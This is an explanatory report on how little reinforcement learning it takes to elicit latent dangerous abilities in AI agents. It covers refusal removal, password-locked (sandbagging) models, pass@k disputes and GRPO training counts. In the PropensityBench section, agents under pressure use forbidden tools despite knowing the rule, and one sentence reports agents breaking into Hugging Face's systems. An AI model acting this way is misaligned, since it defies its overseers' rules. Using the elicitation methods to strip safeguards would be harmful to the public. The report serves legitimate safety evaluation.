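# How little reinforcement learning it takes to bring out dangerous agent behavior that a model already has in it

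## Background: trained models, agents and tests of dangerous ability

Before releasing a new language model (a program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that reads text and writes more of it), an AI company usually tests whether the model could help somebody do serious harm. One standard test covers breaking into computers. A low score on a hacking test isn't always reassuring, because it can have two quite different causes.

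Suppose a tester gives the same forty hacking exercises to two models, and each solves two. The first model attempts every exercise and fails the rest because it misreads the code it is meant to attack. The second declines most of the exercises and abandons several more after a few steps, well short of the limit. Judged by their scores, the two models look equally harmless. If both are then trained a little further, with a reward for every exercise finished, the first may well still solve only two while the second might solve thirty. The tester could not have predicted that difference from the original scores.

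METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, built this distinction into its guidelines for evaluators. It calls a failure "spurious" if a little training data or a bug fix would remove it, and its examples include ethical refusals and giving up with plenty of budget left. A "real" failure has no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a tricky technical concept. METR said it had not tested experimentally whether failures divide this way, and it described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". The idea that refusals are easy to remove therefore entered testing practice as a working assumption, which is a good reason to examine it.

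Capable models often refuse tasks. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models then refused to help Hugging Face with critical defensive work, and the company switched to models it could run itself. Fortune (2026) described the same hazard in OpenAI's Astra model, which might mistake a request to find and patch a security hole for an attack and refuse it. Such a refusal doesn't show whether the model has the skill to do the task. The benchmark in *CyberDualEval* therefore records whether a model complies with a request separately from whether the work it then hands in is correct.

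### How a model comes to refuse

Developers train a language model in stages. In the first, called pretraining, they adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next in an enormous quantity of text. This takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips or more. The resulting base model has a broad stock of information, including whatever dangerous information was in the text.

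Post-training then turns the base model into a product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety document that accompanies their release, describes the goal of this stage as an assistant whose behavior fits a written statement of values. Post-training includes refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and the model is trained to produce the kind they rated highly.

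The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field by a large group of experts, separates two strategies. Developers can remove harmful material from the pretraining text so that models never learn it, or they can train models to resist misuse "even when they possess potentially dangerous knowledge". The second strategy, which includes refusal training, may leave the knowledge in a model and only teach it a habit of not using it. Whether a particular model still has the knowledge has to be tested, because a model can refuse a request whether or not it has the knowledge to fulfill it.

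Companies also add safeguards outside a model's weights, such as classifiers, which are separate programs that monitor conversations and can block them. The two Claude models have identical weights but different safeguards. Fable 5.1, which is for general use, has extra blocks on risky biology and hacking, and Mythos 5.1, which is for vetted customers, relaxes some of them.

### Demonstrations and rewards

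Anyone who has a model's weights can continue training it. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on far less data than the original training used. It has two main forms.

In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies demonstrations, each of which pairs a request with the response the model should have given. Training adjusts the weights to make those responses more probable. This requires a person or a stronger model that can produce the right response. It can also teach the model new information contained in the demonstrations.

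In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts at a task, so it needs no demonstrations. A scorer rates each attempt, and training makes the behavior in the high-scoring attempts more likely. The scorer may be a second model trained to predict what people prefer. For programming tasks it is more often an automatic check, a setup that *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) and much of the recent literature call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

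Unlike a demonstration, a reward can only strengthen something the model has already done. If a model never gets into the practice computer, a trainer who rewards only success has nothing to reward, however many attempts the model makes. (In practice, trainers usually run several attempts at a task and compare their scores, and a set of identical scores gives no signal.) This is the main theoretical reason to expect a *short* run of reinforcement learning to bring out what is already in a model, because it shifts the odds among things the model sometimes does. The argument weakens as the run gets longer. Each improvement puts new behavior within reach, which can then be rewarded too, and after enough rounds a model may do things it would never have hit upon at the start.

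### Agents and episodes

A chatbot that only answers questions has limited scope for harm, so the concern here is with agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps. Software around the model, known as scaffolding, runs the text the model writes as a command on a computer and returns the result as text for the model to read. This loop repeats until the model signals that it has finished or uses up its allowance, normally a set number of tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. Since the model can end the loop itself, how long it keeps going is part of its behavior, and training can change it.

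As a harmless example, an agent might be asked to fix a calendar program that gives the wrong weekday in leap years. It gets a copy of the code and a user's complaint. It opens some files, runs the program, sees the error and changes a line. When it runs the program again, it finds that the change has broken something else, so it repairs that and submits its work. A checker then runs the program's test suite. The strictest rule considered in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the agent a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. A less strict rule gives a reward in proportion to the number of tests passed.

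That complete attempt, from complaint to score, is one episode. Researchers also call it a rollout or a trajectory. *EPO* (2025), which presents a training method for agents, gives the standard notation. An episode τ is a sequence

τ = (s₀, a₀, r₀, …, s_T, a_T, r_T),

where s is what the agent sees at each turn, a is what it does, r is the reward it receives, and T numbers the last turn. Every reward before the last turn is zero. The return for the whole episode is then just the final reward, R(τ) = r_T, which is either 0 or 1.

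The agent may take two hundred actions and get back a single yes or no. All two hundred share the credit or the blame, including any mistakes in a run that ended well. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) points out that it gets harder as tasks get longer. It also makes the episode an awkward unit for measuring the amount of training. A thousand episodes of a long task can use a great deal of computing and still yield at most a thousand bits of information about success, so the amount of training is small when measured by information but perhaps not when measured by computing.

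A reward can depend on more than success. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a setup in which the agent makes ten complete attempts at each programming problem, and the reward combines the test result with a penalty for length. There is no penalty below a threshold number of steps. Above it, the penalty grows linearly until it reaches −1 at the maximum permitted length, which cancels the reward for success. This rule gives the agent an incentive to finish early, whether or not its programming skill changes. A different rule could teach an agent to keep working longer.

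The same setup would also work for harmful tasks. Instead of running a test suite, the checker could check whether an agent has retrieved a secret file from a practice network.

### What the tests are for

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes capability evaluation as systematic testing of how well a model performs tasks relevant to some area of risk. An evaluation in an area such as biological weapons or cyberattack is called a dangerous-capability evaluation. Some are automated. In others, experts probe the model by hand, or researchers compare how far people get at a task with and without the model.

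*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses to test agents. An attack on the network takes 32 steps across roughly 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. An agent's score is the number of steps it completes for a given number of tokens. The network has no active defenders, so a high score does not mean that a model could take down a well-guarded company. A low score is also hard to interpret. AISI cautions that when an agent stalls halfway, the record of its progress does not show whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. This is a subtler version of the puzzle about the two models, and it does not involve refusal.

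Companies use these results to decide whether and how to release a model. Most leading companies have published safety policies that require them to apply stated safeguards if a model's measured abilities cross a stated threshold. These safeguards might mean restricting access to verified users or withholding the model altogether. OpenAI, for example, places a model at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, among other things, the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. Anthropic decided against general release of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a large jump in its capabilities, and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive security work.

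A policy of this kind depends on the accuracy of the measurement that triggers it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) use the term "false negative" in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* for a dangerous capability that exists but goes undetected. A model that has such a capability but would not try to use it is likely to produce a false negative if the tester looks only at the unmodified model, meaning the model exactly as the developer releases it.

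Developers usually deal with this by testing a helpful-only model, a version trained without refusals or with them removed. Anthropic took several of its biology scores for Mythos 5.1 from such a version because the tests were "prone to refusal-based underperformance". OpenAI's policy, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes it, calls for a test version with "a negligible rate of safety-based refusals", and gives fine-tuning as an example of what to add if the company plans to publish the weights. Charnock and colleagues point out that many outside evaluators, by contrast, can only send queries to a model and read its replies, and that guardrails may hide what the model can do from testers who have to wait for the public version.

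### Why publishing the weights changes the problem

With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights and customers use the model through the developer's service. The developer can watch for misuse, ban users, quickly add a filter or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run the model and train it further. This is useful because a hospital can run the model without sending patient records to anyone, researchers can study its internals, and nobody can change or switch off a copy that others rely on.

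Once someone has downloaded a model, though, its developer can no longer monitor how that copy is used or cut off access by closing an account. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that a developer who regrets a release can slow the spread by halting further downloads, but cannot undo the release, because other people already have copies. Those people can also train the model, as its developer did, by giving it their own demonstrations or by setting it tasks and rewarding it for whatever they like.

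Users may modify a model after it is tested, so a score for the unmodified model may not describe the one they use. The developer of a closed model can correct a bad estimate later, with some difficulty, but an estimate for an open-weight model has to account before release for any changes that someone with some computing power might make afterwards.

### The claim under examination

The claim is that a small amount of reinforcement learning is enough to bring out dangerous agent behavior that a model already has in it, because the training mainly makes the model willing to take up such tasks and persistent in finishing them, and adds little to what it knows or can do. It breaks into three questions:

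1. How little training is enough?
2. What does that training change in the model?
3. What follows for tests of unmodified models, and for decisions to publish weights?

The amount of training needed to change a model's behavior does not necessarily indicate how much dangerous ability the model has. A model might stop refusing after very little training and still be unable to do anything dangerous, in which case its original low score was accurate. Another might have every skill that long tasks require but need a lot of training to persist at them. No published experiment appears to have measured how many episodes it takes to bring out dangerous behavior in an agent built on one of the most capable models. The available evidence comes from similar experiments, and its strength depends on how closely they resemble that case.

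## Telling willingness and persistence apart from knowledge and skill

Saying that a model "already has" an ability could mean several things. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) offers three informal definitions. A model *exhibits* an ability if it produces good responses across a representative range of inputs. It *possesses* an ability if it exhibits that ability under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the ability itself. For example, if the task is to translate single words from French to English, the prompt can reasonably ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it can't include a French–English dictionary. An ability is *hidden* from a developer or auditor if some prompt would reveal it but the developer or auditor doesn't know which one.

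On these definitions, one successful prompt proves that a model has an ability, but repeated failures are only weak evidence that it lacks one, because a better prompt might still work. Psychologists have the same problem when they test people. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who understands that other people can hold false beliefs but fails a test of this because she misunderstands the wording of the question.

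Greenblatt and colleagues add a caveat that matters a great deal here. Their notion of possession covers what someone could get out of a model by prompting it. It leaves out what fine-tuning could easily bring out, which is exactly what the users of an open-weight model can reach. The broader term *latent ability* covers both: an ability the model has but does not show under ordinary prompting. The broader term has a cost, though. A tester can read a prompt and see whether it contains the dictionary, but nobody can read a training run in that way, and enough training can teach a model things it never knew. (Greenblatt and colleagues got around this by hiding abilities behind a password themselves, so that they knew the abilities were there.)

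### A simple model of success

An agent needs four things to complete a dangerous task. *Knowledge* is information it can state or use, such as how a certain class of software flaw works. *Skill* is the ability to turn that information into correct steps, for instance to find such a flaw in an unfamiliar program. *Willingness* is how often the agent attempts a task instead of refusing it, and *persistence* is how long it keeps working usefully before it stops or declares the task impossible. Willingness and persistence are dispositions, or tendencies to act in a certain way when able.

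A rough model puts these together:

success rate = share of tasks taken up × share of those pursued long enough × share of those solved

The last share stands for knowledge and skill combined. The table applies the formula to two invented models, one able and one not, before and after a change that affects only their dispositions.

| Invented model | Takes up | Pursues long enough | Solves | Success rate |
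|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able, before | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.5% |
| Able, after | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 38% |
| Unable, before | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.03% |
| Unable, after | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.76% |

The change multiplies both success rates by about 25, but the unable model still fails more than 99 times in 100. Because the success rate is disposition multiplied by ability, it can never exceed the last factor, ability, which is 50% for one model and 1% for the other. Before the change, both models would more likely than not score zero on a test of forty tasks.

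Multiplying the shares is valid because each one counts only the tasks that passed the previous stage. But the last factor may not stay at 0.5 as the first two rise. A model may refuse the most harmful tasks and accept the mild ones, and if the harmful tasks are also harder, its solving rate will drop once it starts accepting them. Persistence also depends on skill, because an agent that has run out of ideas has good reason to stop, and making it continue may only waste steps.

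There can also be too much of a disposition. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from the standard model of test-taking, in which more ability always means a better chance of success. They argue that tendencies work differently, and that success is likeliest when a tendency lies inside an "ideal band":

P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ))

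Here θ is the strength of the tendency, b₁ and b₂ are the lower and upper limits of the band, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The parameter a sets how steeply success falls off at the limits, and A scales the peak to 1. Suppose a model biased toward red has to pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, even a slight bias leads to the wrong choice, but if the blue pot holds $200, the model can be quite strongly biased and still choose correctly.

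Persistence plausibly also has a useful middle range. An agent that drops an approach at the first error will miss solutions, while one that never drops a bad approach will use up its allowance. The second factor in the simple model is therefore the share of tasks the agent pursues *usefully* for long enough, and training that only makes it continue longer won't necessarily raise that share.

### Do ability and disposition really come apart?

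The simple model would be of little use if more able models always had the same dispositions. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 5,874 simulated tasks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation (an AI system copying itself or gathering resources for itself). Each task gives an agent a safe tool and one that relies on a dangerous capability, both of which are supposed to complete the task. The instructions forbid the dangerous tool and describe the harm it would do. Because the tools carry out the difficult steps, the agent's choice between them reveals little about its skill.

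The researchers made the safe tool return an error every time and told the agent that the error was not its fault. They then sent up to twelve messages that increased the pressure, for example with nearer deadlines or more senior senders. A model's score is the share of tasks in which it used the forbidden tool at any point.

Across twelve models, the average score was 18.6% without pressure and 46.9% with it. Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 3.7% to 77.8%, while Claude Sonnet 4, which started at nearly the same score, rose only to 12.2%. The runs with pressure also gave the agents many more turns in which to misbehave, which may explain some of the increase. Giving the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name, while leaving its description and the warnings unchanged, raised the score of OpenAI's o4-mini under pressure from 15.8% to 59.3%. The models knew the rule. When asked directly, they answered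 in over 99% of cases that they were not allowed to use the forbidden tool.

Sehwag and colleagues also compared the scores with a popular ranking of general ability and found a correlation of about 0.10. They describe it in one place as a link between ability and misbehavior and in another as a link between ability and safety, but the direction hardly matters for a correlation this small. With only twelve models, a true correlation anywhere between roughly −0.5 and 0.6 would fit the data, so this is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. The changes within each model are more convincing, because the same weights, with the same knowledge and skill, behaved very differently when only the messages or a tool's name changed.

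The benchmark measures whether an agent will take a forbidden shortcut on an otherwise legitimate job. Being willing to do that is different from being willing to accept a harmful request from a user, and a model could well be willing to do one but not the other.

### Testing what a training run changed

Suppose a model scores 2% on a hacking test, and 40% after further training. Three tests can help show whether the training changed the model's dispositions or its abilities, but each can mislead.

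The simplest test is to ask the model factual questions before and after training, using only questions that the unmodified model doesn't refuse. If the answers are no better afterwards, the training probably didn't supply much information. But the questions a model refuses are likely to be the ones most relevant to the dangerous behavior. The test also doesn't measure skill, since an agent can get better at using what it knows without learning anything new.

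A knowledge score can also rise because the model has learned to format its answers correctly. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on mathematics. Its score rose from 5% to 17.5% when answers had to be both correct and in a prescribed format, but changed much less when they ignored the format. The share of answers in the right format rose from 9% to 53%, so most of the apparent improvement in mathematics came from better formatting. Anyone who uses the knowledge test therefore has to grade content separately from format.

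Another test is whether training on a few examples in one domain improves performance in others. A handful of programming exercises can't contain much chemistry, so if chemistry scores jump as well, the exercises presumably changed something general, such as the model's willingness to try. Greenblatt and colleagues saw improvement carry over between domains in their password-locked models, but they had deliberately locked those domains in similar ways. An ordinary model's poor performance in different domains may not have a common cause.

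Skills can also transfer to tasks a model was not trained on. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on single operations in unfamiliar algebraic systems, then tested them on problems that chained two to five operations together. Although the models had never trained on these longer problems, they improved on them because they had become more reliable at each step. The improvement involved no change in willingness. The transfer test is therefore most informative when the domains share little besides the model's reluctance.

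The remaining test is to let the untrained model try many times. If it succeeds now and then, the ability was there, and the training only made it more dependable. Researchers call the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts pass@k. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a task in 1% of attempts has about a 47% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts, and about a 92% chance in 256.

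### The dispute over repeated attempts

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this test on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning problems to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. In one training run, success at the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but had also made them lose some of the rarer ones. Training on worked solutions from a stronger model, by contrast, extended the range of problems a model could solve.

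If this is right in general, it strongly supports the idea that reinforcement learning brings out abilities the model already has. Several later results are consistent with it. Du and colleagues took 29 problems that a model got wrong before training and right afterwards, and found that the untrained model could solve all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a report on practical experience with this kind of training, describes a smaller comparison in which the untrained model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and the trained model solved 19. The team cancelled a longer run because of this result.

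*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) traces the limit to problems the model never solves, which give training nothing to reward, and concludes that training needs outside structure to get past them. Training in stages is one way to provide that structure. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that a model trained this way came to solve every problem in a family of synthetic puzzles designed to require new strategies. What reinforcement learning adds also depends on the model's earlier training. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), it added nothing new when the model had already studied worked solutions to the same questions, but it widened the range of problems solved when applied directly to a partly pretrained model. Even Du and colleagues found a modest real gain in reasoning when they extended their run by 2,000 steps.

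The replies most relevant to dangerous agents concern tasks with many turns, which Yue and colleagues had named as a possible way past the limit. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained an agent to answer questions with a search tool and gave it 64 attempts at each of 300 problems. It solved 251, and the untrained model solved 243. On questions where the second search depended on the result of the first, the trained agent gained five problems and lost one relative to the untrained model. Zhai and colleagues call this a substantial expansion, but the numbers are small. On the mathematics problems, which the agent had not been trained on and attempted without a search tool, it gained three and lost three, which gives some idea of how much of the difference is chance.

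*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* gives broader evidence, from four kinds of interactive task on which trained agents stayed ahead of untrained ones as the number of attempts grew. The researchers also compared the next moves of trained and untrained versions of a 4-billion-parameter model in identical situations. The trained version chose better in only 46.8% of situations on a programming task and 42.8% on a grid game, so it had become better at finishing tasks without becoming better at the typical step. The trained model's individual actions were also fairly likely under the untrained model, but the trained model was far more likely to produce a whole successful sequence of them.

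Wang and colleagues offer one explanation. If a task has five steps and a model gets each one right 30% of the time, its chance of completing the task is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. In 128 attempts it will most likely never succeed, and a tester will conclude that it can't do the task. If its success rate on each step rises to 70%, its chance of completing the task rises to 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Wang and colleagues call this a new capability, though one could fairly say that the model already had all the component skills. Either way, when a task is long, as dangerous agent tasks usually are, failing every attempt is poor evidence that the model can't do it.

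The test can mislead in the opposite direction when answers are easy to guess. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) raises this objection to mathematics problems with short numerical answers. Multiple-choice questions are worse, because sixteen random guesses at a question with four options will include the right one 99% of the time. Yue and colleagues anticipated the problem and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions the models had solved. On one set, the untrained model had produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 questions. Guessing therefore doesn't explain their result, and it is hardly a concern in hacking, because a model can't break into a network by choosing from a short list of answers.

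Refusals are a bigger concern for dangerous tasks. The *p* in the formula is the chance of getting through all three stages of the simple model, so a model that always refuses a task will fail all of a thousand attempts, however skilled it is. To measure ability by repeated attempts, a tester has to remove the refusals first or use a helpful-only model.

The two sides of this dispute disagree less than they seem to, because they have mostly studied different amounts and kinds of training. Short, ordinary runs seem mainly to make the model do more often what it already did occasionally. Longer runs, staged problems and tasks with many turns can do more than that. These results support the claim that a *small* amount of training mainly brings out what is already in the model. The support is weaker for agents than for mathematics, and the experiments used fairly small models on harmless tasks.

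### Hard cases

It can be hard to tell whether a failure reflects a lack of willingness and persistence or a lack of knowledge and skill. Greenblatt and colleagues' dictionary example suggests testing whether a general reminder, the same for every task, would fix the failure. A reminder to check the remaining budget, for example, contains no information about how to attack a particular network, so if it is enough, the model had the ability and wasn't using it. If the model needs a hint specific to the task, it lacked some knowledge or skill.

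When an agent's first approach fails, trying something else takes mostly persistence, but picking something that works takes skill. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* tested recovery by inserting a wrong action and letting each version of the model continue. The trained version chose the better next move about two-thirds of the time and completed 38.5% of the programming tasks, against 22.9% for the untrained version. A reminder to try another approach might have closed some of that gap, but is unlikely to have closed all of it, since the trained version was choosing better moves and not just more of them. Recovery from errors therefore seems to mix persistence and skill. It is probably the most important such mixture, because even a skilled agent will make errors on a long task.

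Time management also depends on both habit and skill. In the same experiments, the trained agents' advantage shrank when they had only a few turns, and on some tasks it reversed. They had apparently learned a way of working that suited having many turns, which is more like a habit than a general gain in competence. But an agent also has to estimate how long each approach will take, and if it lacks that skill, a reminder won't provide it.

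The reminder test gives clearer results when the agent is using tools. An agent that keeps writing a command in the wrong format needs only one line of instructions, while one that runs a scan correctly but can't interpret the output lacks knowledge or skill. Zhai and colleagues found that their search agent improved mainly in how it used the information it retrieved, and much less in what it searched for, so most of that gain was in skill.

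Testers have to make such judgments whenever they decide which failures to discount. METR's *autonomy evals guide* warns that testers can overestimate a model's abilities by treating a real limitation as easily fixed, or underestimate them by missing an easy fix. When failures are this ambiguous, it is more honest to report two scores, one that assumes a little training would fix them and one that assumes it wouldn't.

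## How much training it takes, and in what unit it is counted

"A small amount of training" might mean few prompts, demonstrations, episodes or training steps, or little money. For a single run, these numbers can differ by a factor of a million.

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case from mathematics. Training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a single word problem, about the pressure of wind on a sail, raised its score on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems from 36% to 74%. Training it instead on 1,209 problems, including the sail problem, raised the score only slightly more, to 75.2%.

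The model attempted that one example a great many times, however. Reinforcement learning proceeds in steps, each consisting of a batch of attempts and an adjustment of the weights. The number of episodes is therefore

episodes = training steps × prompts per step × attempts per prompt

Wang, Yang and colleagues filled each step with 128 copies of the sail problem and had the model attempt each copy eight times, for 1,024 attempts, or episodes, per step. The run on this one problem scored best at step 1,860, after about 1.9 million episodes. The run on 1,209 problems used steps of the same size and scored best at step 1,160, after about 1.2 million episodes, so the run on one problem took more episodes to reach its best score.

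Most of the improvement came early, though. Training on a different single problem took the model to 64% in only 20 steps, or about 20,000 attempts. Much of this early gain doesn't seem to depend on learning which answers are right. When the researchers changed the "correct" answer to the sail problem to 929,725, which the model practically never gave, the score still reached 64.4%. It reached 63.4% when they gave no reward for answers and trained the model only with a term that favors more varied output. The researchers attribute a large part of the gain, whether the model trained on one problem or 1,209, to learning to present answers in the expected format. The gain is smaller for models with less to fix. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model from another family, improved by an average of only 1.5 points across six mathematics tests after training on the sail problem.

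This is good evidence that training can bring out ability a model already has, but weak evidence that little training is needed, because training on "one example" takes about 20,000 to 2 million attempts, depending on how much of the gain one wants. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026), where "one" is also the number of prompts, reports that training on a single well-chosen mathematics problem also improves reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a problem written specially to combine several disciplines works better still.

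### Abilities hidden behind a password

The password-locked models that Greenblatt and colleagues built in 2024 show how much training it takes to recover an ability that a model certainly has. The researchers trained each model, which had about 7 billion parameters, to imitate a strong solver if the prompt contained a password and a much weaker model if it didn't. They then tried to recover the strong behavior through further training without the password.

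They did this for four tasks: writing programs, solving math problems, explaining what is wrong with a piece of code, and answering multiple-choice questions. On the three tasks that require long written answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. The multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. The researchers suggest that a full written solution gives the model more information than a single letter and is harder to memorize. The number of demonstrations again understates the amount of training, because they trained on the same few demonstrations for many passes.

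When the demonstrations came from a weaker model and were often wrong, the locked model outperformed that model but stayed below its own hidden level of ability, however many demonstrations it was trained on. On the code explanations, even good demonstrations did not bring it fully up to that level, probably because it could not imitate their style well.

Demonstrations from one branch of mathematics also restored performance in the others, and when a model was locked on both programming and mathematics, demonstrations in either subject improved performance in both. This usually worked even when each subject had its own password, although models with several passwords were less securely locked to begin with. But demonstrations from a subject that had never been locked did little to unlock the rest. By analogy, training an agent on ordinary tasks it already does might not make it more likely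 to do tasks it avoids.

A lock that researchers train into a model may be easier to break than one that arises naturally. Greenblatt and colleagues locked their models with a short round of fine-tuning, and other researchers had found that such changes tend to be superficial. To check whether this mattered, they used toy models of 18 million parameters that applied simple functions to short strings of digits. Models that had the lock from the start of training took two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models that learned the task first and were locked afterwards, though the number was still small. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which used password-locked versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, similarly warns that these may be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms because of its own goals.

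Outside such experiments, a trainer can't be sure whether a few hundred demonstrations have recovered an ability or taught a new one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose to tell these apart by measuring training in bits. Just before the model trains on an example, one can record how much probability it gave to the right answer. The lower the probability, the more bits it would take to tell the model the answer. Their measure adds up these costs and subtracts what the finished model would need for the same number of new examples:

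EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L(θ*)

Here ℓ is the model's loss on the i-th answer yᵢ to question xᵢ, measured just before it trains on that example, n is the number of examples, and L(θ*) is the finished model's average loss per new example. The difference is the amount of generally useful information that training put into the weights.

Suppose two models both start by guessing among four options, a loss of 2 bits per answer, and both end at 0.5 bits after 1,000 examples. One makes the whole improvement after five examples, so its excess is 5 × 1.5, or 7.5 bits. The other improves evenly over all 1,000, for an excess of about 750 bits. Their scores before and after training are identical, but the first looks like a model that already had the ability, and the second like one that had to be taught it. Donoway and colleagues develop this measure with theory and toy models, and they caution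 that learning the answer format also produces a quick early drop. The measure also assumes that the trainer can supply the right answers, so it doesn't apply directly to reinforcement learning.

### When there is only a reward

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried to unlock their models by rewarding correct answers instead of showing them good demonstrations. In each of 50 rounds, the model wrote 640 solutions and the researchers trained it on the best 64. A full run therefore used 32,000 solutions, compared with a handful of demonstrations. The training recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining faulty code.

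In mathematics it worked badly. The weak model that the locked models imitated was so poor at mathematics that they produced almost no correct solutions to select. A model locked to produce random text did not improve either. Yet all of these models had been trained to solve the problems well when given the password. So the cost of reinforcement learning depends on how often a model shows an ability without being asked the right way, and the mere presence of the ability doesn't settle it. (It depends on the trainer, too. The researchers also tried PPO, a standard algorithm, and found it difficult to get working.)

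The reason is clearest in the method that most of the recent experiments use, group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model makes several attempts at the same task, which together form a group. Each attempt i gets a reward rᵢ, and the trainer computes its advantage, meaning how much better it did than the average of its group:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_N)

Training then makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the actions in attempts with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

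Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a practice hacking exercise, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. If one attempt succeeds, the average reward is 1/16. The successful attempt has an advantage of 15/16 and each failure has −1/16, so training pushes the model strongly toward what worked. If all 16 fail, the average is 0, every advantage is 0 − 0 = 0, and the weights do not change, even if one attempt was a single command short of success. The weights also stay the same when all 16 succeed. A reward that gives partial credit can separate the near miss from the other failures. Greenblatt and colleagues found that graded rewards sped up their training somewhat without changing the overall results.

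### Counting successful groups

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how many useful groups a run needs. They used a small artificial world where they could control how often a model showed the behavior they wanted.

In their puzzle, a locked chest blocks the way out of a room, and a key and a hammer lie beside it. Normally the key works 80% of the time and the hammer does nothing. In one game out of twenty the lock is different, and only the hammer works. A failed key looks the same in both cases, so the player has to judge when to give up on it. After two failures, the chance that the lock is different is

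0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2²) ≈ 57%

and switching to the hammer is the better bet.

The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million such games, with various obstacles and tools. By changing the scripted player whose games the models learned from, they could make the timely switch as common as 1 in 23 decisions or as rare as 1 in 23,000. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for leaving the room in time. The timely switch resembles useful persistence, and the experiment is a small-scale version of the question about dangerous agents, since the models already have the behavior but seldom show it.

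Before each run, they calculated how many groups could be expected to contain at least one attempt that switched to the hammer and won. If task i has a success chance qᵢ per attempt, groups have N attempts, and the run presents each task r times, the expected number is

D = Σ r · (1 − (1 − qᵢ)^N)

The expected number of successful groups predicted which of 400 runs learned to switch. One run in ten learned with about 10 expected successful groups, half learned with about 35, and nine in ten learned with about 80.

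The learning was nearly all or nothing. The researchers tested each model on nine obstacles. In one set of 210 runs, the model learned to switch tools on none of the obstacles in 138 runs, on all nine in 53, and on some in 19. In the successful runs, the model had evidently learned something general, like "if the usual tool fails, try the other one". In one of these runs, the model never tried the alternative tool on a particular obstacle during training, but its probability of switching there still rose by 93 percentage points.

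Training should be counted in groups rather than attempts, because a second success in the same group adds little. When 102,400 attempts were divided into groups of 4 or 16, the model learned to switch in nine runs out of ten, compared with only one in ten for groups of 256. Counting distinct problems is also wrong, because repeating a problem gives a new group and another chance of success. Showing the model the same 400 problems eight times each instead of once raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 10 out of 10. This helps explain how training on a single mathematics problem can work.

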